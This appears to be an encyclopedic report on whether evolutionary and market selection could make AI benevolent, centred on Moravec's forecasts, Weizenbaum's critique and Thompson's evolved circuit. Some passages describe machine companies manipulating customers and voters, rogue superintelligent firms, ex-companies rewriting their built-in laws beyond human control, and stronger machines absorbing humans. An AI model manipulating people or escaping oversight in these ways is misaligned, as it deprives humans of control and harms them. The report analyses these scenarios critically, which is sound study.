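# Evolutionary selection of machine minds as a route to benevolent AI

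## How selection works, and why it was expected to shape machine minds

Evolutionary selection of machine minds is the idea that intelligent machines will get their character much as species got theirs. Many variants appear, some leave more copies than others, and over time the ones that copy best make up most of the population. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, several roboticists and computer scientists expected something like this to happen to artificial intelligence, largely because they doubted that anyone could design a whole mind by hand. Some of them argued that selection would favour machines that cooperate and treat people decently. Critics also assumed that selection would shape machines, but replied that it favours whatever gets copied, whether or not it cares about humans.

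### Three conditions, and no biology

The usual statement of that mechanism goes back to the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, whose *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation), the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal copying), and parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do so too (inheritance). As long as all three hold, the population will change.

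Lewontin's short list of requirements for selection doesn't include genes, scarcity or even life. Any kind of inheritance will do, including the cultural kind. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. Lewontin also describes test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with a copying enzyme and a single RNA molecule. Copying errors produced mutants, and the mutants that copied faster took over. One of them resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical in the tube, it doubled every 2.0 minutes, against 4.1 for the original type; without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant was fitter only when the chemical was present, because fitness, meaning how many copies a variant leaves compared with its rivals, always depends on the surroundings.

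Lewontin's version requires fitness itself to be heritable, but Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that a heritable trait is enough. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height has stopped being an advantage by then. He also describes two types that each split into two offspring, one after a day and the other after two days. The quick type doubles daily while the slow one grows by a factor of about 1.4 a day, so the quick type takes over even though both types have the same number of offspring each time they split. This case is relevant to software, which a computer can copy in seconds.

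Machines seem to meet the conditions for selection easily. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, first applies them to web browsers. Browsers varied, each version built on the last, users dropped Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft later built its next browser on Chrome's underlying technology. He argues that AI agents will likewise differ in goals and skill, that developers will base new ones on old ones, and that some will spread further than others. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more formal argument for families of trained language models, where a successor may inherit its parent's internal settings or learn from its parent's outputs. It concludes that selection occurs if descendants inherit enough, differ enough and spread unequally.

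None of this gives a direction. The three conditions guarantee that a population will change and leave open what it will change into.

### Who decides what gets copied

The direction depends on what does the sorting, and three arrangements come up again and again in writing about machine minds.

Natural selection needs nobody to choose the winners. In a broth of bacteria, those that multiply faster become more common. The same happened to the programs in Tierra, an artificial-life system of the early 1990s that selected them only for copying themselves.

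In directed selection, or breeding, a person or a program scores the variants and decides which ones to copy. Farmers have long done this with crops and livestock. The biologist Richard Dawkins did it on a computer with "biomorphs", branching figures specified by nine genes. He picked the figures he liked, let them produce mutated offspring, and picked again. Starting from a single dot, he reached an insect in 29 generations. *Evolutionary Computing*, a chapter of the book *Without Miracles*, remarks that this is quite unlike evolution in the wild, because a human does all the selecting.

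In market selection, programs or firms that earn enough money survive and spread, and the others disappear. Buyers each choose products for their own reasons, and none of them needs to have a view about what machine minds in general should be like.

Godfrey-Smith says the split between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. It matters a good deal to anyone hoping for decent machines, because a breeder who dislikes the results can change the selection criterion, and nobody can do that in the wild. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) draws nearly the same line, between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) accepts the distinction and treats it as decisive, arguing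 that whether evolving AI turns dangerous depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Markets are hard to place in either category, because humans make every purchase but the overall result may be one that no human chose.

### One round of a genetic algorithm

In computing, the best-known tool for breeding is the genetic algorithm, which John Holland of the University of Michigan first described in the 1960s. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, explains it with a robot that has to get from the entrance of a building to the exit in at most 100 moves. Two binary digits encode each move (10 for forward, 01 for left, and so on), so a string of 200 digits is a complete route. The programmer starts with a population of random strings, nearly all of them hopeless. One round then goes like this:

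1. Score every string. Let the robot follow the route and measure how far from the exit it ends up. A smaller distance earns a higher score. This scoring rule is the fitness function.
2. Pick two parents at random, giving better chances to higher scores. A good string may become a parent several times.
3. Cross them over. Cut both strings at the same random point and swap the tails. Cutting 10000100 and 11111111 after the third digit gives 10011111 and 11100100.
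4. Mutate the offspring. Flip each digit with a small probability, perhaps one in a thousand.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there are as many offspring as there were strings at the start, then throw the old population away and score the new one.

A typical run takes 50 to 500 rounds and often ends with one or more very good strings that nobody wrote. The designer specifies what they want through the encoding and, above all, the score. In *Genetic Algorithms*, Holland (1992) lists business profit, game payoffs and error rates among the things a score might measure. In the robot example, the score measures distance from the exit, so a route that scrapes against every wall scores as well as a careful one that stops at the same spot.

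### A ten per cent advantage, and a buyer who refuses

A little arithmetic shows how strong a small difference in copying can be. Take 100 robots, of which 10 carry a new design, and suppose that the new design leaves 1.1 copies for every 1.0 that the others leave. The odds of meeting the new design start at 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Each generation multiplies those odds by 1.1, so after *t* generations they are

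(1/9) × 1.1^*t*.

After 50 generations, the odds are 1.1^50 / 9, or about 13 to 1, so roughly 93% of the robots carry the new design. This is the average outcome, and in a real fleet of 100, bad luck could wipe out the first ten early on. Lewontin does the same kind of calculation for pollen, where an advantage of 2.7 to 1 cuts the losing gene's frequency tenfold in about 2.3 generations.

The calculation uses the starting share, the number of generations and the factor 1.1, but not the design's effect on humans. The curve would be the same whether the extra tenth of a copy came from handling children more gently, using cheaper motors, or frightening owners into ordering a spare.

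If a buyer objects to the new design and refuses a fifth of its copies, the design leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 copies for every 1.0 its rivals leave. The ratio of its copies to theirs then shrinks each generation instead of growing.

| Generation | Share of the new design, no refusals | Share when the buyer refuses one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 22% | 3% |
| 25 | 55% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 93% | 0.02% |

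By the nineteenth generation, the expected number in a fleet of 100 is below one. The buyer could be less strict, since refusing one copy in eleven exactly cancels the advantage and refusing more reverses it. If the buyer refuses every copy, the line ends when the first ten robots wear out.

Real buyers do behave like this when a fault affects them. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), recalls that industrial customers routinely rejected mobile robots that worked perfectly for a month and then wedged themselves in a corner, fell down the stairs or rolled over an employee's foot. Customers would accept little less than six months without a mishap. But buyers will only refuse a product for the harm it does if they notice the harm and mind it. These customers saw the accidents, and the people affected were their own staff. If the harm falls on strangers, or shows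 only years later, the factor may stay at 1.1. Hendrycks adds that a product can win adoption by merely appearing useful, in which case a design can exploit the buyer's judgement.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested how much the payment rule matters. Their market had 20 agents, all running the same language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. Each agent began with 1,000 units of play money. In each round, every agent answered the same sum with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units. Any agent whose balance fell below zero was replaced by a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

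In one version a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right four times in five to break even. In the other, errors were free but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit, so an agent had to answer within 100 tokens to break even. After 25 rounds, average accuracy went from 37% to 94% under the fine, and from 37% to 10% under the token charge. The agents never learned the rule, got no feedback and had no memory. All the adaptation happened in the population, as prompts demanding careful working spread under the fine and prompts like "You are a silent calculator" spread under the token charge.

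In the second market, putting a price on tokens lowered accuracy, even though no one paid for wrong answers. The model gets sums right mostly by writing out its working, which uses tokens.

The researchers also ran a control with no selection, in which two random agents left each round and random survivors supplied the replacements. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it leaves open the possibility that rewording alone makes prompts favour more careful work, so some of the rise to 94% may not be due to the market. The fall to 10% is the more convincing half of the result because it ran against any such tendency. Both results come from one model doing one kind of task. The researchers also concede that the set-up is close to a genetic algorithm with money as the score, since they wrote the payment rule themselves.

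### Cooperation, obedience and benevolence

Arguments about decent machines often slide between three different things, so it helps to fix the words.

Cooperation means acting, for whatever reason, in a way that benefits another party. For example, two delivery firms might run route-planning programs that swap traffic reports because this saves each firm fuel. If one firm leaves town, the programs stop sharing reports because the exchange no longer benefits both firms.

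Obedience means doing what someone in charge orders. An obedient warehouse robot halts when the supervisor presses the stop button, even if halting leaves a worker pinned under a shelf.

Benevolence means caring about humans' welfare for its own sake, even when they can give nothing in return. For example, a bedridden man may be unable to pay a care robot, give it an order or tell anyone whether it brought him water. The robot is benevolent if it brings the water because his thirst matters to it.

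An onlooker might not be able to tell these apart in ordinary circumstances. The care robot could be bringing water because the man's family pays for the service or because a nurse told it to, and the difference would show only once the payments had stopped and the nurse was gone. Evidence that selection favours cooperation therefore does not by itself show that it favours benevolence. When Hendrycks calls an AI "selfish", he means that its behaviour spreads its own kind, often at others' expense, regardless of its intentions, so a machine that is not selfish in this sense could still care about nobody.

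### Why evolution appealed around 1990

AI researchers had once thought it straightforward to write the rules of intelligence by hand, as in expert systems, which are programs built from a specialist's explicit rules. By the mid-1990s, Mitchell reports, many had concluded that the rules were too complex for anyone to write from the top down. Evolution offered an alternative, since it had already produced intelligence without a designer, and Holland held out the prospect of breeding programs that solve problems "even when no person can fully understand their structure". Computing was also getting cheaper, which helped because evolutionary methods must score whole populations repeatedly. By Moravec's figures, the computing power that a given sum could buy had doubled every two years before the 1980s, then every 18 months, and roughly every year in the 1990s. By 1992 artificial life, the study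 of lifelike processes in computers and other artefacts, was an active enough research field for the journalist Steven Levy to write a book about it, *Artificial Life*. The results fell somewhat short of the enthusiasm. In *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, Toffoli (2000) judged that genetic algorithms had ended up with only a modest role as a design tool in science and engineering.

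Many texts from this period, and quite a few later ones, are forecasts, which need not include advice on how to build a safe machine. Moravec, for example, described a future he expected, with tame robots on Earth and wild ones in space. Only some authors went further and proposed selection, through breeding or trade, as a way to make AI safe.

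## Moravec's mind children: tame robots on Earth, wild ones in space

Hans Moravec, a co-founder of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, published his forecast of machine evolution in the book *Mind Children* (1988), returned to it in the article *The Age of Robots* (1993), and updated it in a second book, *Robot* (1999). He called future intelligent machines "mind children" and regarded them as humanity's descendants. He expected the ones that stayed on Earth to be tame, because people would tax them, buy from them and write laws into their software. The ones that left for space would be wild, since no human law would hold there and natural selection would determine which of them lasted. He still thought the wild ones were likely to stay decent, because a bad reputation does serious harm to anyone who lives forever.

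### Four generations of robots

By the early 1990s a desk-sized computer could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but no robot could reliably find and move the pieces on a real board. Moravec attributed this gap to evolution. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, and perhaps less than a hundred thousand on abstract reasoning, so the skills that feel effortless to us need the most machinery. He therefore wanted engineers to give robots a few abilities at a time, in roughly the order animals evolved them.

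To estimate how much computing power this would take, he compared the human retina with computer-vision programs that detect edges and motion. Matching the retina took about a billion computations a second. Scaling up to the whole brain gave ten trillion a second, or 10 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Calculating machines had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, so he expected the hardware to be ready in less than fifty years. His timetable had four generations of "universal robots", general-purpose machines that would run application programs the way personal computers do.

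| Generation | Dates | MIPS | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Moving around, seeing and handling ordinary objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulating the world and rehearsing tasks |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Human | Reasoning, and turning goals into programs |

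A first-generation robot would have "the personality of a washing machine". If it got stuck in a cramped kitchen, the owner would have to rearrange the kitchen or find new software. A second-generation robot would make some false starts but probably solve the problem itself. A third-generation robot would practise in simulation first. A fourth-generation robot could take an instruction as general as "earn a living" and write itself a detailed program to carry it out.

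Engineers make nearly all the choices in Moravec's account, so "robot evolution" is mostly a loose analogy. The exception is the second generation of robots, whose character would depend on a set of conditioning programs, each rewarding or discouraging some kind of behaviour. The programs would interact in ways too complex to predict, and testing rough candidates in real robots could wreck the robots or hurt the testers, so Moravec expected manufacturers to screen the candidates in simulation on factory supercomputers. This is close to breeding, because the manufacturer sets the test and discards the candidates that fail.

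Moravec soon had to revise his timetable. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) raised the figure for the fourth generation tenfold, to 30 million MIPS, which put it above his own estimate for the brain. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer pointed out that human-level robots had been forty years away in 1988 and were still forty years away. Moravec began his answer with the word "Patience". In *Robots*, Moravec (2000) predicted lizard-scale minds around 2020 and the competence of larger mammals around 2030, ten years or more behind the original schedule. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that machines would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, on computers running 100 trillion instructions a second, ten times his 1993 figure for the brain.

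Moravec's hardware forecast has held up better than his robotics forecast. In 1988 he predicted that about $1,000 would buy some ten trillion operations a second by the 2030s. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) calls this "remarkably accurate" but describes robotics as still confined to the factory. That is one essayist's opinion, in a list of interview questions he drafted with language models, but the contrast is clear. On Moravec's 1993 timetable, robots that learn on the job would have been working everywhere by 2020 and might have become the largest industry on Earth. Language models that write and reason well also arrived before robots with good hands. Moravec had scheduled reasoning robots for last, although he always held that reasoning was easier to mechanise. The missed dates don't much weaken his argument about selection, because it depends on what selects the machines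 rather than on when they arrive.

### A pension from birth

Once robots do nearly all the work, people no longer earn wages, and robots don't buy goods. Moravec worried that money would pile up in the automated industries while warehouses filled with goods that nobody could afford. Shareholders would still collect dividends, but he doubted that a jobless majority would tolerate a small class of hereditary capitalists, and he expected them to vote themselves an income from taxes on the robot industries. In the United States, the government could do this through Social Security, by gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". As examples of how people might then live, he gave the Gulf oil states, where foreign workers do the work that robots would do, and Switzerland.

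Machines would run the companies as well as staff them. Household robots would be consumer goods, with looks and manners to suit the customer. Very different robots would mine, build and do research, and Moravec expected their design to depend mostly on physical constraints and little on human whim. Consumers' tastes would therefore directly shape only the robots they deal with.

The companies would depend on people in several ways. Common goods would be too cheap to earn much profit, so to pay its taxes a company would have to keep inventing new products that customers wanted. A company that interested no one would go under. Moravec noted that the law already lets a corporation own property and sign contracts but doesn't give it a right to life.

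Only humans would vote, and their votes would set the taxes. Moravec expected some debate about keeping very superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage" but thought people should have few qualms about it. He argued that enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance because humans inherit needs of their own, whereas engineers can build a robot to enjoy its role. He cited the worker castes of social insects and self-sacrificing mothers as similar results of evolution.

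The law would be built into the companies' minds. Moravec imagined each mind in two parts. A very powerful part would simulate the world and make plans, and a much simpler part would mark the possible outcomes as good or bad. The simple part would give the company its character, so people would insert the rules there. He had in mind an elaborate version of the Three Laws of Robotics, which keep the robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction from harming people. It might include the whole body of corporate law, with human rights, anti-trust provisions and weightings for when rules conflict. Companies built like this would have "no desire to cheat", but they might still find creative readings of the rules, so there would have to be a period of tuning.

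He acknowledged that an accident or a malicious human could still produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals. He proposed "police" clauses that would make law-abiding companies act together against an outlaw, by refusing it services or by force. The anti-trust clauses would limit collusion and make any overgrown company split into competitors. Other clauses would limit what companies could sell to people, since a human could do a lot of harm with the wrong product.

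### What the customers contribute

Customers make companies inventive and attentive in this scheme, but they provide little of the protection. A company could sell wonderful toys to one community and poison another's river without losing sales, because its buyers would still be happy. The built-in law has to stop such a company, and if that fails, the police clauses have to.

The customers' money also comes from the companies. Suppose the robot companies together pay 100 in tax, the government hands out the 100 as pensions, and the pensioners spend it all on robot goods. The companies have their 100 back and have given away the goods. Any one company can still gain by winning more than its share of the spending, so each has a reason to please people. But as a group the companies are supplying humanity for nothing, and competition for customers gives them no reason to continue. Moravec seems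 to have seen this, since he wrote that voters' main job would be to make sure the robot industries went on supporting them. But he expected communities that taxed too heavily to drive the companies away and lose the revenue.

He also expected the companies to win sales by building more and more accurate models of human psychology and manipulating customers with subtle cues and nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He described this as the superintelligences "just doing their job", not as lawbreaking.

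This is a serious problem for any argument that market selection makes machines decent. The industrial customers who rejected unreliable mobile robots could see when a robot fell down the stairs. Customers can't judge a product that way if the seller has steered them into wanting it, and market selection then rewards skill at steering. The same people vote on the taxes and the built-in laws, so a company that can steer customers could presumably steer voters too, unless its built-in laws already forbid it.

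The tame half of the forecast is therefore mainly a proposal about design, backed by force. The market determines which products survive, but engineers make the companies law-abiding before they enter it. The result is closest to obedience. Moravec wrote that the companies would be "happy to die to ensure their legality". That is devotion to the law, so the bedridden man who can neither pay nor complain gets his water if the law covers people like him. A robot built to enjoy looking after humans might be benevolent in the full sense, but somebody would also have to build it that way.

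### How a company becomes an Ex

Robot companies would have two reasons to move some of their work into space. Voters would put high taxes on large, dangerous facilities on Earth, and companies competing for customers would need ever bigger research projects. Moravec thought machines would do well in the sunlit vacuum that kills living things. A company could send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where it would use local material to grow into a research station and send new designs back to Earth.

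A station whose parent company survived would still have concerns on Earth. If the parent failed, the station would be on its own, and Moravec called such a station an Ex, the same word he used for former humans. He wanted to let people on Earth improve their health, looks, intelligence and lifespan only within broad human limits, because people who turned themselves into ever-growing robots might trample everyone else. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up their legal standing as a human, and with it their income, vote, police protection and right to live on Earth. In exchange they would get complete freedom and enough money to set up a homestead in space.

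The system relies on customers, who can bankrupt a company on Earth but can't reach its offshoots among the asteroids. Oddly, bankruptcy sets those offshoots free. The ex-companies would all descend from firms that failed in the market. Many of those firms would have failed for ordinary reasons, such as a rival with a better product, but their failure would still free their offshoots.

Human law would then lose its influence. An ex-company far from people and taxes would seldom meet a situation to which its built-in laws applied, and no voters would insist that it keep those laws as it rewrote its own software. Ex-humans would never have had such laws.

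Moravec compared the Exes' world to a drop of pond water under a microscope, except that some of the creatures could be the size of planets and far more intelligent than people. Some Exes would defend territory near the sun or out among the comets, and others would leave for the stars. Large ones would absorb small ones, divide, or send out colonies. Parasites would also evolve, many of them from parts of larger beings. He expected clashes but thought superintelligent foresight would let Exes settle most of them by compromise, joint venture, merger or "mutually beneficial surrenders".

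### Selection among beings that design themselves

Exes would change mainly by rebuilding themselves, which allows jumps that a species can't make, such as a sudden switch to iron bones. Radio makers made that kind of jump when they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors but kept the same circuit principle. Moravec still wrote that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter", because he didn't trust foresight very far, even in a superintelligence. Nobody can predict well how something more complex than themselves will behave, and a prototype reveals only the problems that turn up quickly. Exes that made one big mistake, or too many small ones, would die. The lucky few that had mostly chosen well would found the next generations.

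Moravec suggested that an Ex might stay stable by dividing its mind into two parts. The detailed design would change constantly, while a "constitution" of general principles would deliberately be left unquestioned and almost never altered. Occasionally a clause might change through an accident or a long study, or one Ex might borrow a clause from another. Some versions of the constitution would help their owners multiply and spread, and others would lead to extinction. The constitutions would therefore evolve, and he called them "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world".

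The Exes meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because their constitutions differ, pass from one Ex to another, and spread at different rates. Each Ex designs itself, but this is still natural selection in the strict sense because nobody chooses which constitutions spread. It would also be slow. If Exes rarely change their constitutions and live more or less forever, selection can act only when one of them dies, divides or copies a neighbour's clause. For a long time, their moral character would depend mostly on what they started with.

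### Why decency might survive

Moravec made his case for decent Exes in a single paragraph. Taken apart, it runs like this:

1. Exes start out decent. Ex-companies are likely to keep much of their corporate law, and ex-humans their ordinary decency, since there is little reason to choose to become a psychopath.
2. They hold on to these fundamentals, because the effects of changing them are too hard to predict.
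3. They live for a very long time, so a reputation, good or bad, stays with them.
4. They have room to remember everyone. A human can keep up relationships with about two hundred people, while an Ex would have a memory like a credit bureau's, with space for billions.
5. There is a lot to gain from exchanges and joint ventures.
6. Trustworthy Exes find partners for these far more easily than cheaters do.
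7. Exes that gain more survive longer and spread their constitutions more widely.

If all this is true, constitutions that include decency should do well. Moravec only implied that gaining more leads to spreading further, but this link is what turns a business advantage into an evolutionary one. His points about long lives, long memories and gains from exchange resemble game theorists' earlier findings about players who expect to meet again.

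The appeal to inertia is modest and fairly convincing, because it requires only that decency be harmless enough that nobody bothers to remove it, even if it brings no advantage. The comparison with a credit bureau is weaker. A bureau can keep a record on a person because the person has one body and one date of birth, but Exes would merge, divide, change form often and trade whole personalities. An Ex that had cheated its partners could split off a new entity with no history, or absorb a trusted neighbour and go on trading under its name. The constitution could serve as a fixed identity, but only if other Exes could inspect it.

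Moravec said that "a reputation for decency" had predictable advantages. Being decent is one way to get such a reputation, and with billions of long memories around it may be the easiest, but the reward goes to conduct that others notice. That conduct is mostly keeping bargains, which this report calls cooperation. An Ex could honour every contract for a million years and do nothing for a being with which it had no contract. Exes that began with some benevolence might keep it, but the reputation argument gives no reason to expect benevolence to spread. Moravec listed aggressiveness and fecundity alongside generosity as traits whose long-term consequences simulations would reveal only imperfectly, and he didn't predict which would win.

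### What happens to the slow

A few paragraphs before the argument about reputation, Moravec wrote that an entity that fails to keep up with its neighbours is "likely to be eaten". Another Ex would take its space, materials, energy and useful thoughts for its own purposes. He thought this might routinely happen to humans who stayed too long on Earth before leaving. A few might escape into deep space. Others might negotiate the terms of their absorption in advance, like "Faust soliciting bids for his soul".

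Moravec can hold both views without contradiction. Decency benefits beings that are useful to each other as partners, and one that has fallen far behind has little to offer. Suppose a fast Ex can gain 2 units of energy a year by trading with a slow neighbour. If it absorbs the neighbour instead, it gets 1,000 units at once, which yield 50 a year at a 5 per cent return, or 48 more than trade. A long life doesn't help the neighbour, because the extra 48 units also recur every year.

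Only the other Exes could change this result. If they shun an Ex that absorbs its neighbours, and the lost business costs it more than 48 a year, the slow neighbour is safe. If they regard absorption as normal, an Ex that has fallen behind has no such protection. Moravec writes cheerfully about recruiters and surrenders, which suggests that he thought absorption was fairly normal.

Moravec wrote that the police clauses could expand into a planetary defence run by the tame companies, so that the safety of people on Earth would not depend on the Exes' good character. But he also expected the space frontier to develop faster than Earth's economy, which means the defenders would at some point fall behind. If the frontier grew at 10 per cent a year and Earth at 5, the frontier's economy would grow about a hundredfold relative to Earth's within a century.

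### Why he was willing to bow out

Moravec accepted that outcome. In *Robot* he wrote that tame superintelligences could protect and support people "for a while", and that the future belonged to the wild ones. He accepted this partly because he thought intelligent machines were inevitable, barring some cataclysm, since every step towards them would benefit the people who made, sold and used them. But he also welcomed it. He saw the machines as "ourselves in more potent form" and as humanity's best hope for a long-term future, so he thought we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

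The word "children" makes this easier to accept, because parents expect their children to outlive them and most would be glad to see them do better. The word also suggests that the machines will share our values, as children often share their parents'. That is partly true of Moravec's Exes, since an ex-human begins as a human and an ex-company begins with human law. Moravec was more cautious about whether the machines would look after us. "Some biological children can be convinced to care for elderly parents," he wrote, and such arrangements need advance planning and diligent maintenance.

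Selection can also remove a value that is inherited faithfully. Suppose that 99 per cent of Exes start with a clause telling them to spare and support humans, and that they leave 0.99 copies for every 1.0 that the others leave. The ratio of Exes with the clause to those without it starts at 99 to 1, shrinks by 1 per cent each generation, and reaches even after about 457 generations. If the clause reduces copying by 10 per cent, this takes 44 generations. A clause that didn't reduce copying could last indefinitely, but supporting beings who can no longer contribute is bound to reduce it somewhat. Since Exes would rarely alter their constitutions, even 44 generations might be an immense stretch of time, so good inheritance could still give humans a long reprieve.

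### Weizenbaum's criticism

In *Mind Children*, Moravec gave a further reason why little would be lost. He argued that a person is the pattern and the process going on in the head and body, and that the rest is jelly, so a machine that preserves the process preserves the person. The machines could also keep nearly everything else about us in their memories, down to the workings of individual minds, while humanity faded quietly away like ageing parents.

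Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, read these passages in a lecture in Klagenfurt, Austria, on 1 February 1990. He was known for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and later for his attacks on his own field. He was the son of Jewish parents and had fled Nazi Germany in 1936. The title of his lecture, *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage* ("Artificial intelligence as the final solution to the human question"), deliberately echoed the Nazis' phrase for the murder of the European Jews.

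Weizenbaum didn't believe anyone could carry out Moravec's programme, but he thought this hardly mattered. He complained that the reviews of *Mind Children* he had read, about 25 of them, all asked whether the programme was feasible and missed the point, which was that respectable scientists were preparing people to accept the end of humanity. Someone who believes humans are on their way out anyway may find a nuclear war less terrible. He recalled a seminar some twenty years earlier with his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky, where someone asked where their loyalty should lie if human beings came into conflict with intelligence in the universe, and only Weizenbaum voted for human beings.

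In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, an interview first published in German in 2000, Pörksen told Weizenbaum that he didn't see the purpose of the Nazi comparison. Weizenbaum granted that his own history had drawn him to it. He wasn't calling Moravec a Nazi, but he said that both degraded human beings and shared the fantasy of a perfect new man, which ends with actual people gone. Nazi propaganda called Jews vermin, and Minsky called the brain a meat machine. Weizenbaum thought that both metaphors destroy reverence for people and make their disappearance seem bearable.

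Weizenbaum's comparison is unfair about the means, since Moravec didn't propose killing anyone and put a good deal of effort into making humanity's retirement comfortable. But Weizenbaum was right that Moravec recommended that humans give way. Moravec also showed no sign of distress when he wrote about late leavers being eaten.

Weizenbaum's objection to the "pattern" view bears more directly on what machines could inherit. He asked his audience to imagine a hand on the shoulder, which means one thing to someone who has been arrested, as he proudly had, and another when the hand is a lover's. To understand either, he said, you need a shoulder, and an artificial one wouldn't be the same. He concluded that nobody could turn a person into a string of digits without losing the person. If he is right, Moravec's machines would have excellent records of us but wouldn't be "ourselves" in any form,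 and the case for stepping aside for them would be much weaker.

Philosophers still disagree about whether a perfect copy of a mind would be the same person. Even if Moravec is right that it would be, this helps little with the ex-companies, because a research station left on an asteroid without its parent company doesn't continue any person's pattern. It began as a division of a business, with corporate law written into its software, and no voters remain to stop it from changing that law.

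## Evolvable hardware: Thompson's circuit and de Garis's artificial brain

Moravec described selection among machines that nobody had built yet. By the mid-1990s, a few engineers were using genetic algorithms to find the wiring for real circuits, on chips that a computer can rewire almost instantly. Their field became known as evolvable hardware. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a small circuit that Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex. It did its job perfectly, but he could only partly explain how. At ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto, Hugo de Garis planned to evolve tens of thousands of small neural networks and join them into an artificial brain. He also wrote that such brains might eventually wipe out humanity.

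### A chip wired by a string of bits

Most chips leave the factory with their circuits fixed. A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on bits in the chip's memory, so writing new bits produces a different circuit. The magazine article *Creatures from primordial silicone* gives the example of a chip that changes from an amplifier into a modem when someone loads a second program.

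Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of an early test version of a Xilinx chip, which had 64 rows of 64 cells. Each cell connects to its four neighbours and can compute a simple logical function of the signals it receives, such as "on if both inputs are on". In each direction, it sends out either that result or a signal received from another side. Eighteen bits configure each cell, so 1,800 bits configure the whole corner.

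A genetic algorithm can score, cross and mutate such strings just as it does with a robot's routes through a building. On many circuits, a random design might connect two outputs and burn something out. Every connection on this chip runs one way, so no string can damage it, and Thompson could load any string and measure what the real chip did.

### Telling two tones apart

Thompson wanted a circuit that could distinguish two square waves (signals that flip between high and low), one at 1,000 cycles a second and the other at 10,000. Ideally, the output would stay at 5 volts for one wave and at 0 for the other.

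Distinguishing the two tones is easy with a clock or a few external timing components, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell passes a signal on within about five nanoseconds, so even a signal that went through all 100 cells in a row would come out after half a microsecond, whereas the faster tone takes 100 microseconds to repeat. The cells would have to form loops that kept time over periods thousands of times longer than their delays. Thompson reports that many people thought this was impossible.

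Thompson started with 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it ten half-second bursts of sound (five of each tone, in shuffled order) and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The score was the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 came from parents that the program picked by rank, with two or three mutated bits each. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

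An earlier version of Thompson's score checked only whether the output counted as high or low. It failed because evolution could only make progress if the score rewarded very small improvements. Thompson also had to adjust the formula so that a plain wire from input to output would score zero. Without the adjustment, quirks in the measurement gave this useless design a small reward, and the population got stuck on it.

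The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever its input. After 220 generations, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for the slow tone and mostly low for the fast one, with very odd waveforms in between. By generation 2,800, this pattern had reversed, which did not affect the score because it depended only on the size of the difference between the two outputs. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and another thousand generations made no visible difference.

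### Cells that led nowhere

Thompson then tried to find out which parts of the circuit mattered. He first traced every path by which a signal could reach the output and ruled out the cells and wires that weren't on one, which were about half of the total. Next, a program picked one cell at a time at random and held its output at a constant 0 or 1, releasing the cell only if performance dropped. By his count, the circuit needed only 32 cells.

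Thompson had already struck out a few of the cells that he couldn't freeze. They had no wired route to the output, yet the circuit worked less well without them. Freezing one in the top left corner caused stray pulses or a slight delay. Freezing one at the bottom right severely impaired the circuit, even though that cell's output went to no other cell. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he left the question open.

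Such effects exist on every chip, but designers work hard to keep them from affecting how a circuit behaves. They break a system into parts and restrict how the parts may interact, because nobody can solve the equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. They also use transistors only as switches that are fully on or fully off. These restrictions make a circuit understandable, but Thompson's program imposed none of them. It measured the voltage at one pin, and any physical effect that improved the voltage could spread through the population. He wrote that some of the intermediate waveforms would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer".

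Thompson partly understood the circuit. He knew which cells mattered and had a short list of possible physical causes. He had also measured its response to other tones, and found that the output stayed at one level below about 1,600 cycles a second and at the other above about 4,500. But he couldn't explain the circuit well enough to predict how it would behave in new conditions, so he had to test it in them.

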